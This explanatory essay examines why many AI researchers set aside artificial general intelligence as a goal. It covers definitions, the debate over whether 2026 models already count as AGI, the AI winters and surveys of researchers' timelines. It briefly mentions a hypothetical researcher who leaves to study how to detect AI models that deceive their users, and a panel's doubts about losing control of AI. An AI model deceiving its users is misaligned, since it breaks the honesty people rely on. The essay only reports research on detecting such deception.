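# Why some leading AI researchers do not pursue artificial general intelligence, and what that means for timelines

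## What it means to set AGI aside as a research goal

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, writing, planning and learning. Some of the largest AI companies are trying to build it, but many prominent AI researchers have chosen other projects. Whether that choice suggests AGI is far off depends on their reasons. Outsiders tend to assume it does, reasoning that AGI can hardly be close if the people who know most about AI are not working on it.

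### Terms

The goal of building artificial general intelligence is older than the term. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin then used Legg's term as the title of a book. The older term, "human-level AI", means much the same, but the definition in Goertzel's book was slightly different. It required some self-understanding, some autonomous self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems, including unfamiliar ones, without setting a human standard.

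The opposite of AGI is narrow AI, a system for one task or one field. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Clare and colleagues, gives playing chess, classifying animal species and ranking web search results as examples. A narrow system can still be highly capable. A pocket calculator, as Musser (2026) points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text) were barely articulate but general.

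*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises a 2023 Google DeepMind scheme that grades AI systems separately on breadth and skill. The Go program AlphaGo counts as “Virtuoso Narrow AI”. A “Competent” AGI would do as well as the median skilled adult across most tasks, and the systems of about 2024 were one level lower, at “Emerging AGI”. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms the best people at nearly every cognitive task.

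Scaling means improving a model by training it with more computing power, more data and more parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what the model has learned. Engineers train a language model to predict the next word of a text. Doing this well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and a user can ask the finished model to attempt almost anything that can be expressed in words. A company can therefore hope to approach AGI by enlarging a kind of system it already has. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 graphics chips at one site in Texas, its largest training run “by far”, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*.

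A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive, usually a probability by a given year. The choice of milestone can move the date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models, cites a survey of AI researchers. The median date in the survey was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Automating labour requires engineers to build the machines and businesses to adopt them.

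### What would count as AGI

The best-known definition of AGI is in OpenAI's charter, which describes it as “highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work”. These systems must act with little supervision and do better than people, while other definitions only require them to match people. Because the definition covers economically valuable work, nursing and plumbing seem to count, although many other definitions leave out physical skill. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, a page on OpenAI's website, instead describes AGI as systems that are “generally smarter than humans”, a definition that doesn't refer to work.

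*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. Each ability counts for a tenth of the score, and 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

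Those scores are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence about the models of December 2026. The rule behind them still applies, and under this definition no level of mathematical ability makes up for a missing memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call their target “human-level AI” as opposed to economy-level AI, and they make no prediction about automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares such definitions, notes that theirs does not settle whether a system that performs well only when someone prompts it would qualify. Such a system would not qualify under OpenAI's charter.

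Burnell and colleagues propose a cognitive profile instead of a single score. Testers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. They would report the share of people the system beat on each of ten faculties. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues thought existing tests were too patchy to produce such a profile reliably, with large gaps in learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking).

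Some definitions of AGI compare a machine with a worker, others with a well-educated adult or a cross-section of the public, so a machine could meet one definition and not another. Some researchers conclude that AGI is a mistaken goal, while others choose a definition and keep working toward it.

### Four questions that people run together

Much of the confusion about researchers who “don't believe in AGI” comes from treating four questions as one:

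1. Is AGI possible? This is a question about minds and machines, and a yes sets no date.
2. When will it come? Here the evidence is about trends in computing, money and the performance of models.
3. Should anyone build it? The answer turns on benefits, dangers and who would control the result.
4. Should this particular researcher work on it now? That depends also on the person's skills, on what other people are already doing, and on whether there is a useful next step to take.

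Researchers who set AGI aside have answered only the fourth question, whether to pursue AGI directly. Direct pursuit means choosing projects because one expects them to lead to AGI. Researchers can decline to do this whatever they believe about the other three questions.

Two hypothetical researchers show how people with very different expectations about AGI can both set it aside as a goal. The first works on speech recognition in 2005. She thinks the brain is a physical system and that machines will eventually do what it does, and she would be glad to see it happen. But she doesn't expect it before 2100 and can't think of an experiment to run this year that would bring it closer, so she works on reducing word recognition errors in telephone systems. The second trains large models at an AI company in 2026. He expects AGI within five years, believes nobody knows how to control it, and resigns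 to study ways of detecting models that deceive their users.

A researcher who thinks AGI is far away and one who thinks it is near may both decline to pursue it directly. A survey that counted only refusals would group them together, so it wouldn't show when either expects AGI to arrive. Expecting AGI soon doesn't force a researcher to refuse, either. A colleague with the same forecast might keep working on it, believing that careful people should get there first.

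The questions can also have different answers in real cases. Goertzel and a small group around him took up AGI despite an AI winter, a period of reduced funding and reputation for the field. He told Musser that talk of building real thinking machines at the time marked a person as “a nutcase”. In its charter, OpenAI undertakes to “directly build” AGI, but it also promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project comes close first, for instance if it has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would then still want AGI to exist but would give up its own attempt, so the third question is separate from the fourth.

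Researchers who don't pursue AGI mostly give one of three reasons. Some think it is so distant that nobody can tell which work leads to it, and that effort should go to problems within reach. Others think it is too poorly defined to be a goal. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes this argument, as does the computer scientist Arseny Moskvichev, who told Science News in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that such a vague goal comes with no roadmap. Still others think the pursuit does harm because it concentrates power, draws attention away from present problems, or may produce uncontrollable systems. The opposing view is that generality is the right goal, because a system able to do most cognitive work could speed up science and raise productivity across the economy.

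### Where things stand in December 2026

OpenAI is the clearest example of a company pursuing AGI. In April, Altman (2026) restated in *Our principles* that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Google DeepMind, another frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general models), treats AGI as a milestone, and Burnell and colleagues wrote their proposal there to measure progress toward it. Science News reported in early 2025 that DeepSeek, in China, had set out to create the first true AGI.

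The strongest models now carry out long stretches of computer work on their own. In an OpenAI demonstration, GPT-6 Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court, according to *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). The company says Astra can lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return, and the model helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. Astra scored 98.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, compared with 7.8 percent for OpenAI's previous best model, Forlini reported. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since.

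### Has AGI already arrived?

At Astra's launch on September 3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Fried reported that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition and closed the briefing with “Welcome to the AGI era.” *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) cites the Washington Post's version of his remark, “I think we're there.” Brockman also told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, rather than in the one big moment he had once expected.

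This was one executive's opinion. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, noted that OpenAI is not officially calling Astra AGI. When a reporter asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called AGI a “mission concept or spiritual concept”. Siegler (2026) quoted this exchange from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it.

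That is a bit harsh, given what Astra can do, but Brockman did have a product to sell. More importantly, he did not compare the model with his own company's charter. A high score on a reasoning test and a video of an agent booking a tennis court are evidence of broad ability, but they don't establish that the model outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Fried added at the time that it was not yet clear how well Astra would do advanced real-world tasks without critical errors.

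Four academics with no model to sell had made a bolder claim earlier in the year. In a 2026 Comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all of the University of California San Diego, argued that current language models already constitute AGI by reasonable standards. Johnson, in the university's account of the piece, sets out their reasoning. We credit other people with general intelligence on the evidence of what they do, and the same sort of evidence should serve for machines. Chen and co-authors arrange it in three tiers:

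- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a separate San Diego experiment from 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did actual people.
- Expert level: gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

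They judged that the leading models had met the first two tiers. Almost no human meets the third, so they do not require it for general intelligence. They also do not require perfection, a body, a humanlike design or autonomy, since a person can lack many abilities and still be generally intelligent.

Knowing how engineers trained a language model is a long way from knowing how it does what it does, and Bergen himself stresses that nobody has a detailed account of how these abilities emerged. This weakens the objection that a person and a language model shouldn't be compared by their outputs alone, since engineers designed the model and know that it works by statistically predicting text.

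The disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is harder to resolve. They also take an individual human as their standard, and months earlier they had scored GPT-5 at 57 percent. They hold that a system that cannot store new long-term memories lacks part of general intelligence. Chen and co-authors regard many features of human cognition as accidents of biology that a different kind of mind could do without. The two groups therefore disagree about whether a machine can make up for a missing faculty with strength elsewhere. More test results won't settle that question, although it would matter less if a model had good long-term memory.

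Musser found the same split among people who have thought about AGI for a long time. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first capable language models, because mastery of language opened up an unlimited range of tasks. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks it has not arrived, because a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet to learn. Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Bach and Goertzel both set a standard that many people could not meet, since most people have no revolutionary ideas and Goertzel's own abilities are hard to match.

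Sarma and colleagues find that differing definitions explain part of the disagreement about AGI timelines, but that people with similar training, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions once the definition is fixed. The choice of definition also changes how a past decision not to pursue AGI looks today. AGI arrived more than seventy years earlier than the speech researcher of 2005 forecast if we use Chen and co-authors' standard, but nobody has yet shown that it has arrived by the standard in OpenAI's charter.

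## How human-level AI lost and regained its standing, 1956 to 2015

Human-level AI was the field's founding goal. In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a workshop at Dartmouth College the following summer. Their proposal introduced the phrase “artificial intelligence” and rested on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate “every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence”. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018), in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”*, notes how ambitious this was when only a handful of digital computers existed, with at most a few tens of kilobytes of memory. Yet the proposers thought the main obstacle was their own inability to write good enough programs.

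Fifty years later, a researcher who talked openly about the same goal risked looking like a crank.

### Early promises

The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon began in the late 1950s, best expressed the original ambition. A user described a problem as a starting situation, a goal and a set of permitted moves. The program compared the situation with the goal, picked out a difference and looked for a move that would reduce it. If that move wasn't yet possible, the program made enabling it a new, smaller goal and repeated the procedure. The procedure wasn't specific to any subject, so in principle it could work on any problem that a user could describe in this form.

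In a 1957 talk, Simon said that there were already machines “that think, that learn and that create”, and that in a “visible future” they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Nils Nilsson quotes the talk in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010). Nilsson worked in AI for fifty years and always wanted the field to aim at human-level AI, so his history is an insider's account with a clear preference for that goal.

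Some early optimists bet money on their predictions. In 1968 the chess player David Levy bet McCarthy and the British researcher Donald Michie that no program would beat him within ten years. In August 1978 Levy played the reigning computer champion, Chess 4.7, and won the match with three wins, one loss and one draw.

Part of the trouble was arithmetic. Many early programs worked by search, which means trying out sequences of moves until one reaches the goal, and the number of possibilities grows very quickly with the size of the problem. Take the puzzle in which a player slides numbered tiles around a frame with one empty space:

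| Board | Tiles | Arrangements a player can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 8 | 181,440 |
| 4 × 4 | 15 | about 10 trillion |
| 5 × 5 | 24 | about 7.8 trillion trillion |

A computer can search every position of a small sliding-tile puzzle, but the number of positions grows so quickly with the size of the board that it cannot do the same for a large one. Researchers called this growth the combinatorial explosion. Rules of thumb can steer a search away from useless moves, and in 1996 Richard Korf and a co-author used better ones to find the shortest solutions to a set of random 24-tile puzzles. But a good rule of thumb for sliding tiles does not help with chess or medicine, so relying on such rules tended to make programs more specialised.

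### Funders ask for results

The Lighthill report of 1973 damaged AI's standing in Britain. The Science Research Council, a main funder of university research, had asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge expert on fluid dynamics, to assess the field. He divided it into advanced automation, computer studies of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that included robotics and language. He supported the first two but harshly criticized the bridge, where he had put most of AI's basic research. He wrote that no part of the field had produced the major impact that researchers had promised around 1960. He argued that search methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones because of the combinatorial explosion.

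Funders cut British AI research substantially. Michie's group at Edinburgh lost its work on the robot Freddy, and Michie later called the episode “an outrage”. Nilsson finds Lighthill's categories idiosyncratic and points out that AI methods were soon put to real use. Most of those uses were specialised, though, so they didn't answer Lighthill's doubts about general methods.

American funders tightened their terms more gradually. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research with a direct and apparent military purpose. At first the amendment mostly created paperwork. Larry Roberts, who ran computing research at the department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), didn't think he had dropped any projects because of it. His office stressed possible impact over theory when it wrote to Congress.

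By the mid-1970s rewording was no longer enough. The agency's director, Stephen Lukasik, wanted milestones in every proposal. In March 1975 J. C. R. Licklider, a manager who sympathised with basic research, asked Nilsson for a chart of his project's planned steps so that he could mark the finished ones in red. George Heilmeier became director that year and wanted a roadmap for the whole AI programme. Licklider warned researchers that any director would naturally ask what national defence had gained from the more than $50 million the agency had spent on basic research over a decade. Heilmeier's own wishes included programs to read Morse code through noise, pick key words out of speech and improve sonar.

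General-purpose work had particular trouble meeting these demands. A sonar team can say which ships it hopes to detect and by when, but a team trying to build general intelligence cannot describe its solutions in advance or, as Nilsson says of basic research, even list all the problems. When he proposed general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, sponsors would ask, "Just exactly what is your robot going to do?" The question was fair, and his answer, that the robot was supposed to be general-purpose, seldom satisfied them.

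### The turn to performance programs

Researchers responded by building what Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, called “performance programs”, which were highly competent within one narrow area. A well-known example is MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that reasoned about infections using rules taken from specialists. It gave useful advice on the cases its rules covered but had no common sense about anything else. MYCIN is said to have accepted McCarthy's input that a male patient had undergone amniocentesis, a test done during pregnancy.

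Researchers turned away from human-level AI partly because of its failures and partly because their tools worked well on other problems. In *Routes to the Summit*, Nilsson compares the search for human-level AI to an attempt on an unclimbed mountain. Some climbers gave up on the summit and said it was nobler to help people along the route. Later the climbing gear became so good that even more of them left for the "green valleys" of biology, business and defence, where it solved problems that had little to do with the summit. A researcher could have a satisfying career there, with grateful users and results to show a funder.

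Brooks doesn't accept that his colleagues gave up on general intelligence, which he writes “has always been the goal”. He says the field split into planning, vision, language, robotics and many other specialities because nobody could keep up with all of it, and specialists then founded their own journals and conferences. Early researchers wrote programs about toy blocks because they could make progress on them, and they hoped the lessons would carry over.

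Brooks offers no survey to back this up, and it's hard to believe of every researcher. But his account and Nilsson's are compatible if we separate what people hoped for from how they chose their projects. A vision researcher in 1985 might have entered the field hoping to build thinking machines, and kept that hope, while choosing each project for what it would do for vision.

### How ambition came to cost reputation

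AI boomed commercially in the early 1980s, as new companies formed and sponsors came to expect far too much. Some researchers foresaw the downturn that followed. At the 1984 meeting of the field's main American scientific society, now the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Drew McDermott of Yale chaired a panel on whether AI could avoid a dark age. He wanted to prevent an “AI winter” by “disciplining ourselves and educating the public”.

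DARPA's budget for basic AI research and a related military computing programme fell from $47 million in 1987 to $31 million in 1989. AI companies closed, and AAAI's membership shrank until it levelled off at between 4,000 and 5,000 in 1996. Nilsson calls this downturn the “AI winter”, a term other writers also apply to the cuts of the 1970s. Jacob Schwartz, who ran DARPA's computing office from 1987 to 1989, thought AI had a history of small successes in particular areas followed by failure to reach the broader goals. One of Nilsson's projects was cut during Schwartz's tenure, while Carnegie Mellon University received more money for speech understanding and self-driving vehicles.

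McDermott's word “disciplining” helps explain how a funding problem became a problem of reputation. When one researcher makes a wild promise and it fails, sponsors grow suspicious of the whole field. Everyone else then has a reason to discourage the next promise, even if they privately think human-level AI is possible. Young researchers depend on those colleagues for jobs, grants and favourable reviews, so it would be prudent for them to talk about error rates and avoid the subject of thinking machines.

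Other computer scientists could be openly contemptuous. Nilsson once asked Edsger Dijkstra, one of the most admired programmers of his generation, what he thought of AI. Dijkstra conceded in his reply, *A somewhat open letter to Nils J. Nilsson*, that automatic theorem proving was “a respectable branch of AI”. He said a little more in its favour, then added that this was about the best he could say.

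In its later report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) similarly attributes the winters to over-promising and recalls that other computer scientists often viewed the field with scepticism. Before the success of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), many machine-learning researchers avoided the phrase “artificial intelligence” and stressed the statistical rigour of their work. The community learned to be careful and to avoid speculating about the future, so outsiders such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom did so instead.

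Nilsson thought this caution had gone too far. Bostrom quotes his complaint in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Santilli reproduces online. Nilsson had heard colleagues say that people used to criticise AI for its “flossiness”, but the field had since made solid progress, so “let us not risk losing our respectability”. He believed this worry had a “stultifying effect” and had moved effort away from “strong AI”, by which he meant attempts to mechanise human-level intelligence, and toward “weak AI”, which provides aids to human thought.

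This evidence comes from informal accounts, not measurements. Nilsson was defending the kind of research he wanted to do, and the chapter in the AAAI report is a short sketch by a group of experienced researchers chaired by Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell. Still, people in a field would notice a change in its vocabulary, and these accounts agree that there was one. If they are right, researchers' silence about AGI in those decades is poor evidence of what they believed, because those who thought it impossible and those who thought it fifty years away would both have kept quiet.

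The caution also did some good. Nilsson himself describes research from the 1980s onward as technically and mathematically deeper than earlier work, with stronger links to statistics and control engineering. Machine learning benefited too.

### The return of the goal

In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson predicted that the field was about to turn back toward programs with general, humanlike competence, which would use specialised programs as tools, much as people do. He was right about the design, since language models now use calculators, databases and planning software in roughly this way. But he expected the turn about ten years too early.

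Pei Wang dates the revival to roughly 2004 to 2007 in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, still updated), his online introduction to the field. Part of it happened within mainstream AI. In 2005 Nilsson published an article whose title, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, played on the reaction he expected. At Stanford, Andrew Ng led work on STAIR, a robot meant to fetch objects, tidy rooms and talk with people. His team presented it as a break with a thirty-year trend of working on fragmented subfields. The robot learned where to grip things from thousands of computer-generated pictures of common objects such as mugs and staplers. When tested on kinds of objects it had never seen, it picked them up 87.8 percent of the time.

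A more determined effort came from outside the mainstream. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin began collecting chapters for a book on AGI in 2001 and published it in 2006. About 40 researchers attended a workshop on AGI that year. According to Wang, one of the new field's organisers, they disagreed about what AGI was and how to build it, but agreed that intelligence should be studied as a whole. Many of them saw AGI as the original AI, renamed to distinguish it from the specialised work that had come to be called AI. In the workshop's proceedings, Wang and Goertzel felt they had to answer the charges that AGI was “nothing but hype” and that it was too early to work on it. Since mainstream AI did not widely share their view, the researchers started their own annual conference in 2008 and a journal in 2009.

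The AGI research community was tiny. Brooks counted 47 papers in its journal over about ten years, while a computer-vision journal he had co-founded in 1987 had published 2,080 articles. He found the AGI papers mostly theoretical and saw no working system in them that displayed meaningful intelligence. His count helps correct the idea that these researchers were close to building AGI, but it is a poor measure of their influence, because some of the people around them went on to start companies.

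Mainstream AI researchers also considered the field's long-term future. In 2008 the president of AAAI commissioned a panel on the subject, chaired by Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman. It was asked to consider the prospect of machines that reach or surpass human abilities, the possible loss of human control, and the legal and economic effects. The panel's 25 members included Ng and several other leaders of the field, but not Goertzel, Wang or Legg. Many of the members met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

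That August, the chairs reported that the panel was sceptical overall. Members doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, or a coming "singularity", or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They favoured more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Doubting these outcomes is different from thinking human-level AI impossible or not worth attempting. Ng was building a general-purpose robot at the time.

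### DeepMind and OpenAI

Shane Legg, from whom Goertzel had taken the term AGI, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to build general intelligence. Legg told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s had put a person on the “lunatic fringe”, and that DeepMind's founders still met a lot of eye-rolling at conferences when they started. Goertzel remembers a similar reaction from those years.

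DeepMind didn't need the approval of skeptics because its founders raised money from private investors, some of whom wanted AGI for its own sake. This let them avoid the grant committees that had asked Nilsson what his robot was going to do. Google bought the company in 2014. Wang credits deep learning's progress since 2012 with reviving hopes of human-level AI, and several large companies began to describe their results as steps toward AGI.

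OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a non-profit, with pledges of $1 billion from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and other backers. Its founders used the older term "human-level AI" in their announcement. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Altman recalled that people had thought the founders were insane to say they would work on AGI. He also said that an eminent scientist at a large industrial laboratory had told reporters in private messages that OpenAI's people weren't very good and that it was ridiculous to talk about AGI.

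Altman's and Legg's stories fit what Nilsson, Wang and AAAI describe, and Nilsson, at least, had no company to promote. That agreement matters because founders of successful companies like to remember that everyone doubted them, and Altman didn't name the scientist.

By early 2016, AGI had investors and two well-funded laboratories, but many academics still found the subject uncomfortable. That February, two months after OpenAI's announcement, Bostrom spoke at AAAI's annual conference in Phoenix about machines that exceed human abilities. In *Artificial intelligence: where's the philosophical scrutiny?*, Conitzer (2016) wrote that no speaker there in recent memory had been more controversial.

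## The view that AGI is too far off to guide work

Researchers who disliked talk of AGI had an argument as well as a reputation to protect. It runs roughly like this:

1. AGI is at least decades away.
2. Nobody can see from here which steps lead to it.
3. Research advances through problems on which people can measure their progress.
4. So a researcher will achieve more by working on nearer problems.

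The argument's two premises, that AGI is far off and that nobody can see the steps toward it, don't depend on each other. AGI could be close and still be hard to aim at because nobody can see the steps. A patient researcher could also take an obvious next step even if AGI were a century off. In practice, most people who made the argument believed both premises, and they often inferred that AGI was far off because they couldn't see the steps.

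### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known version of this view comes from Andrew Ng, who had led the household-robot project at Stanford and by 2015 was working for the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview that February for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that people may have colonised Mars in a few hundred years, and crowding and pollution may be killing them there, but nobody can do anything useful about it today. Evil AI, he said, might be hundreds or thousands of years off, “so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that”.

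Ng concluded that people learn very differently from translation programs, and that human-level AI would require “significantly different algorithms and ideas”. His evidence was that the programs had by then been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

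Ng was explaining why he didn't work on safety, which is a different choice from declining to build AGI. The distance to AGI matters more for safety work in one respect, because precautions designed for today's programs may be useless if AGI is built from parts that nobody has invented yet. But misjudging that distance is also more serious for safety researchers, who may not get another chance if they start too late, than for researchers trying to build AGI, who would be beaten to it by others.

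His view of building AGI was milder. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, a Quora answer he wrote while at Baidu, he said that everyone hoped for a technological breakthrough but nobody could predict when one would come. He was excited about programs that learn from unlabelled data. That was a good nearer-term problem to choose, since language models now learn mostly from unlabelled text.

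### Hinton's five-year limit

Geoffrey Hinton, who had championed neural networks through decades of neglect, was more guarded about dates. Maclean's interviewed him for *The meaning of AlphaGo, the AI program that beat a Go champ* in March 2016, just after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. He thought human-level ability would require networks with as many parameters as the brain has synapses, the adjustable connections between neurons. He put that number at about 1,000 trillion, a million times more than the largest networks had at the time. Asked for a date, he said “More than five years” and refused to predict beyond that, because he didn't think anyone could see further ahead.

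Hinton's remark can be turned into a rough forecast. A million is about twenty doublings, so the largest network would match the brain in size around 2036 if it doubled every year, or around 2056 if it doubled every two years. Hinton didn't do this calculation, and size alone might not be enough. But he had named a quantity that engineers knew how to increase, which is more of a path toward AGI than Ng could see.

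Refusing to forecast is also different from forecasting a long wait, because someone who can't see past five years has no grounds for ruling out AGI in year six. Hinton did privately lean toward a long wait, though. The Decoder quoted him recalling in 2023 that he had thought machines smarter than people were “30 to 50 years or even longer away”.

### How many researchers thought AGI was distant

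AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes a survey of senior AI researchers by Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. In March 2016, AAAI sent the anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who are honoured for long records of contribution to AI. Etzioni quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked a single question, which was when we would achieve it. Eighty Fellows (41 percent) replied.

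| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. One Fellow wrote, "Centuries most likely. But not never," in a comment that BioEdge reproduced.

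Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected to Etzioni's argument in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had answered “more than 25 years” in Etzioni's survey, but he was worried about the risk. The survey hadn't asked about threats. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni could have run the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, and that his reasoning would also justify ignoring climate change.

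They are right about what the answers support. The survey is also a poor guide to AGI because it asked about superintelligence, which is a higher bar, and because its open-ended option grouped a Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 with one who expected it in 2945. No system had met Bostrom's definition when the survey's ten-year window closed in March 2026, so events haven't yet contradicted any of the eighty Fellows' answers.

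A few years earlier, between 2011 and 2013, Alexander Kruel had emailed more detailed questions to researchers and published their replies on LessWrong, an online forum with many members who worry about AI. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces the wording. Kruel asked people to assume that no catastrophe would halt progress, and to name the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Nils Nilsson, who received an earlier version about “human-level machine intelligence”, substituted his own test, which was whether a machine could do about 80 percent of human jobs.

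| Respondent | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Loosemore | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Monica Anderson | 2020 | 2026 | 2034 |
| Eray Özkural | 2025 | 2030 | 2045 |
| Laurent Orseau | 2017 | 2032 | 2100 |
| Nils Nilsson | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
| Kevin Korb | 2050 | 2200 | 2500 |

Others wouldn't give dates. Hector Levesque replied “No idea”. David Plaisted noted that human-level AI always seems to come later than people expect, and he wasn't worried about the risks because he found the problems so difficult. John Tromp expected computers to master only well-defined, specialised tasks in his lifetime and declined to predict more than forty years ahead. Peter Bentley didn't think the field was on track to make something as clever as a frog, though he wished it were.

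Kruel wrote to whoever was well known, widely cited or recommended to him, so we can't use the replies to estimate how common any view was among researchers. Loosemore, Anderson, Özkural and Orseau, who gave the earliest dates in the table, were all trying to build general AI themselves. They may have chosen this work because they thought general AI was near, or doing the work may have led them to think so. The replies are consistent with both explanations. The same doubt applies to researchers who worked on narrow problems and thought AGI was remote.

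Vael Gates ran the most systematic of these inquiries, in February and March 2022. According to *Interviews*, Gates's online collection of the results, 92 of the 97 interviewees were randomly selected from submissions to two leading machine-learning conferences, and the other five came from recommendations. The interviewees were much younger than Etzioni's Fellows, with a median age of about 30, and 38 were doctoral students. Gates described AI with the cognitive abilities to replace all current human jobs, then asked whether and when it would exist.

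At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 said it would. Many gave more than one answer, so the analysis also sorts each person into a single group, using the earliest date they mentioned unless they gave a very wide range:

| Answer | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 19 |
| 50–200 years | 24 |
| More than 200 years | 9 |
| Very wide range | 20 |
| Never | 21 |
| No usable answer | 4 |

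By this count, 54 of the 97 said AGI would never arrive or was more than fifty years away. One person did most of the sorting and the categories were rough, so small differences between the groups mean little. But it's fair to say that machine-learning researchers in early 2022 commonly believed AGI was far off, and that about a fifth disagreed outright.

People who said “never” most often explained that they couldn't see AGI coming from current progress, which is the premise about invisible steps. Gates also asked some of them about doing alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of those said they would need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive.

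All of these opinions were recorded before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Some researchers may also have absorbed their view from the field. In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 comment for New Scientist, the AI researcher David Krueger argued that after several failed cycles of hype, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had narrowed their ambitions to tasks such as autonomous driving. Before 2012, he too had doubted that human-level AI would come in his lifetime. If Krueger is right, many researchers in these surveys were repeating the field's lesson from the AI winters, and their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would be.

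### Can anyone see the steps?

In *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22*, an anonymous computational neuroscientist interviewed by Gates puts general AI “50 plus years” away and says it is too far off to estimate well. The neuroscientist argues that every small advance takes a great deal of work, that many more are needed, and that failure at any one of them could limit what current methods can do. The neuroscientist also says that AI was improving exponentially, but that anything that later levels off does the same at first.

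If AGI needs ten advances and each has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35 percent. But this calculation assumes that researchers get one attempt at each advance and can't work around a failure. In practice they try again or find another route, so a long list of steps is a better reason to expect delay than to expect that AGI will never come. The list may also be wrong. The neuroscientist expected general intelligence to require agents with bodies, which learn and perceive at the same time, but language models have since become far more general without bodies.

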